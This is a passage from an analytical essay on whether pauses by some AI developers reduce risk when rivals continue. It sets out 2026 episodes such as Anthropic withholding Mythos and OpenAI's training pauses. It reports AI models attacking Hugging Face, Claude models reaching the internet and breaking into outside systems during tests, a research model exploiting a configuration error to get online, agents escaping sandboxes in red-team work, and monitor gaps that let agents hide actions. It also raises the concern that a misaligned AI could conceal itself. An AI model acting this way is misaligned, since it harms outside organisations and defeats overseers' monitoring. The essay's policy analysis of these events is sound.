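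Kokotajlo also thinks three months is nowhere near enough, and expects the work to take more than a year. The most serious failures might stay hidden, because an AI that knew it was misaligned could conceal this until it no longer had to. Developers would then lack the quick feedback that lets them fix ordinary faults. He also expects developers would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training runs with a different design.

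He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But if part of that decade went into producing trustworthy AI researchers as good as human ones, a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast might finish the job in a few years. So his optimism about ten years depends on the same automation that makes late months valuable. Overall, though, he thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

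Short delays also look small compared with the pace of new model releases. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) criticises Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, so the waits would total 84 days. In the 8% example, that would lower the risk from 75% to 67%, but the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic's staff and older models could keep working on capabilities.

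Short delays may be useful even if alignment is a hard problem, because a company may not need a complete solution. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says that solving alignment definitively could easily take many years, and that developers can't count on waiting that long. The writer still expects that they can muddle through in a way that makes a good outcome likely. If so, a delay doesn't have to last until a particular date to be useful, and an extra round of testing could catch an otherwise disastrous fault.

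The value of the gained time also depends on how sure we are that the problem takes decades. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the risk stays at 75% whatever anyone does in the next two years. Otherwise, each month removes 8% of the hazard. Seven months then lower the risk to 64%, and two years lower it to 46%. The 50% chance halves the benefit of the extra time, and only near-certainty that the problem takes decades would eliminate that benefit.

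### When waiting adds danger

As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, waiting also prolongs exposure to the systems that developers have already built.

Suppose existing systems add 0.03 of hazard for each month of delay, roughly a 3% chance of catastrophe per month, and each month of safety work removes 8% of the later hazard that remains. The first month removes 0.11, so waiting is clearly worthwhile at the start. But each month removes less than the one before, and after 16 months another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes. By then the total risk has fallen from 75% to 57%. If the developer waits for 24 months, it rises back to about 60%.

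If safety work removes only 1.8% of the hazard per month, even the first month's work removes less than 0.03. Waiting seven months would then raise the risk to 76%. If nobody does any safety work during the delay, waiting adds danger unless the existing systems pose no risk at all. Safety work could stop if a company quit training new models but moved its staff and computing power to selling the old ones. Kokotajlo supports rules that might require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Such a rule would slow capabilities research, but it could also keep many more copies of existing models running.

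*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that waiting to pause until AI can do the research probably brings a substantial risk of takeover before the pause, if developers' methods for controlling untrusted AI stop working by then. Developers could instead pause when they might no longer be able to control smarter systems. In a scenario where time is short, the roadmap still favours accepting some of the earlier risk to leave more time for making sure that AI systems can safely take over the work.

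A developer can reduce its contribution to the exposure by taking its most dangerous systems out of use while it works on them, but under partial adoption it can't take its rivals' systems out of use.

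## What happened when developers held back in 2026

Leading AI developers held back at least six times in 2026 by keeping finished models from the public, pausing training, or delaying the start of the next model. Each time, their rivals were free to carry on, so these episodes are the closest we have to real trials of partial adoption. In each, we can check whether rivals slowed down and how soon another company reached the capability that the first had withheld.

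| Developer | What it restricted | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a Mythos-level model | February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack by May |
| OpenAI | Some training, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Anthropic reported a pause of its own |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | OpenAI restarted its largest run and released GPT-6 Astra |
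| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry |

### How long Mythos stayed out of reach

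Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February. In April it opened Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hacking. The public got access in June, when Anthropic's safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In October a critic accused Anthropic of caring only about winning the race to superintelligence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, including this four-month delay (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

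OpenAI caught up on at least one measure before the four months were over. In May the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, as Mythos had. This was about a month after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and three months after Anthropic had trained it. From then on, withholding Mythos no longer kept this ability inside one company. The two models weren't necessarily equally good at hacking, since the test only shows that both had reached a certain level.

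The result shows how short a delay can be when two companies are nearly level. It isn't evidence of how OpenAI responded to Anthropic's restraint, because OpenAI had almost certainly started work on GPT-5.5 before April. Open-weight models presumably took longer to match Mythos Preview. If they trailed it by the four to seven months that the institute estimated in July for cyber tasks, a comparable model would have become available for anyone to download between August and November.

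Amodei says the wait gave many companies time to prepare for AI that is good at hacking. This seems plausible, and a few months matter more for fixing software than for solving alignment. But the wait mainly helped against people who misuse AI, since Anthropic still had the model and could use it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly a capability spreads than of how much restraint lowers the risk from misaligned AI.

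### Pauses that followed accidents

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it calls "critical". The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it released Astra, having decided that the model did reach the critical level.

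On 31 August Anthropic reported that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic had its own reasons to do this, apart from the other company's pause. In July a review of its tests had found three cases in which Claude models reached the live internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had found similar faults in their own models, so each might have paused whatever the other did.

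The overlap fits the idea that a pause is more likely to spread when it comes with evidence of a shared fault. But if so, publishing the evidence might have been enough without the pause.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

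The company used some of that time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It says it found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them. So even 11 days were long enough to find and fix security flaws, though not to show that the models would no longer try to escape.

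Some of this depends on OpenAI's own account. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

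OpenAI's rivals kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

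Anthropic and Google must have planned the September launches well before they heard about OpenAI's decisions, because nobody can train, test and launch a frontier model in two days. So the launches don't show that either company took advantage of OpenAI's caution, only that neither cancelled its plans. We also can't tell from Google's launch dates whether it later sped up because OpenAI had stepped back, or slowed down and released fewer models than it otherwise would have.

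The pauses were also too short to show up in the usual measures. At the average pace of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 0.4 points in 11 days and about 1.6 in six weeks, too little to stand out from the uncertainty in the scores. Even if every rival had matched OpenAI's September pause, the index probably wouldn't have shown it.

A rival that wanted to match the pause would have had trouble knowing when it ended. OpenAI went back to full training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, and the public learned of it only because the company chose to disclose it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slow pace more easily when they notice quickly that a rival has sped up.

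Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back more than either pause did. OpenAI had shared first place on the index with Anthropic in October, but by 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead. This fits Anthropic's warning in June that a company pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. But the index covers only released models, so a company can drop in the rankings and keep its technical position. In September OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, that had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

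### A delay that no accident prompted

The clearest case of deliberate restraint came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model develops its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He wrote that the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

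The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These moves could matter more for safety than the dates. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security by January, it will extend the delay.

Smaller-scale capabilities research continues in the meantime, and Amodei accepts that this will make up for some of the lost time. It may make up for more than it once would have. METR recently estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At 1.9 times the usual speed, six weeks of research achieves as much as 11 weeks without AI, or slightly more. But some work can't go ahead without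 the new model, so the delay still sets Anthropic back somewhat.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the announcement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, which described it as a risk to investors. It also kept releasing products, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in the listing documents would carry legal risk.

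Because of the earlier disclosure, rivals could have known about the delay for more than a month before Amodei's essay. No company is known to have postponed a training run in that time and cited Anthropic's delay as the reason. This is weak evidence that nobody followed, since companies rarely publish their training schedules, a rival might have slowed down without saying why, and developers might need longer to respond.

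Freedom Bunker quotes one reaction that contrasted Amodei's call for government limits with Google's apparent progress towards self-improving AI. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of this. But we can't tell from his remark whether Google's plans had changed.

### What rivals did copy

Rivals endorsed restraint much faster than they practised it. Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from the essay to the last endorsement.

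Some support for slowing down predated Amodei's essay. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for tools to slow the field. Six days before the essay, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The summer's accidents could have persuaded several companies to slow down at about the same time, and the essay may only have made it easier for them to say so publicly.

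Altman also said that by pacing he meant AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Outsiders can hardly check this, because they never see how fast OpenAI could otherwise have gone, and even a company that released a stronger model every month could be keeping such a commitment.

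The clearest example of one company copying another concerns access for evaluators. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic hadn't waited for its rivals to agree, so this is evidence that one company's voluntary step can lead another to follow.

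Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive the promised access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data.

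thezvi thinks both companies have done something useful but have fallen short of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that audits would remain under the companies' control until they settled the terms and made them public.

Even full access for evaluators would differ from a slowdown. A company gives up more by delaying a training run for six weeks, which shrinks its lead, than by admitting six evaluators, which reduces its secrecy, so it's no surprise that rivals copied evaluator access first. Evaluators could make a pause easier later by confirming that a company has stopped, and Altman expects monitoring to slow development somewhat. But OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is weak evidence about whether it would match a pause.

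According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI would have had less reason to say either if its rivals had clearly paused too.

### Resistance to slowing down

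Not every company joined in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. These positions are compatible, because a developer can think it should wait when it finds a problem itself without thinking it should wait when a rival finds one.

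President Donald Trump pushed back as well. His administration has favoured light regulation, largely so that the United States can stay ahead of China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" four days before Amodei's essay, arguing that the Chinese wouldn't. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same argument about China after the essay appeared, but dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that they only wanted regulation that favoured them.

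Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, but by late October it had decided to delay its next pretraining run. It did roughly what Sacks had asked, though for a period it chose itself.

Bessent was right that nobody in China had announced a similar pause. Berkowitz found no comparable change of mind there in September, and DeepSeek had released a new model by October. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, reportedly because of American limits on chips and new obstacles to distillation. Its delay is better evidence that rivals slow down when they lack what they need to continue than that they follow the Americans' example.

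On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*) and concern internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. Each company is supposed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these deadlines limits how fast anyone can develop AI.

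The Accord includes every American company mentioned here as a leader of the field, but it isn't a capability restriction, because a company that met every deadline could still train its next model as quickly as it liked. The Accord's controls might make that model safer, but that wouldn't be evidence about the effect of partial restriction. The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this doesn't limit how quickly anyone develops AI either.

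### The search for a common limit

By early December, the companies were discussing a limit that might apply to all of them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold in a series. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models.

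Amodei wants Congress to make every American frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build stronger ones. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

Any such rule needs a measure of capability that rivals accept. In November Pachocki published a record of how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

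Anthropic responded within weeks. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Labs rarely release such data, so this is another case, like that of the evaluators, of one company copying another's openness, but the limits themselves were still only a proposal.

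Kaplan also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss but keep making its models more capable. Rivals would see that it had kept its promise, but the danger they wanted to limit would continue to grow.
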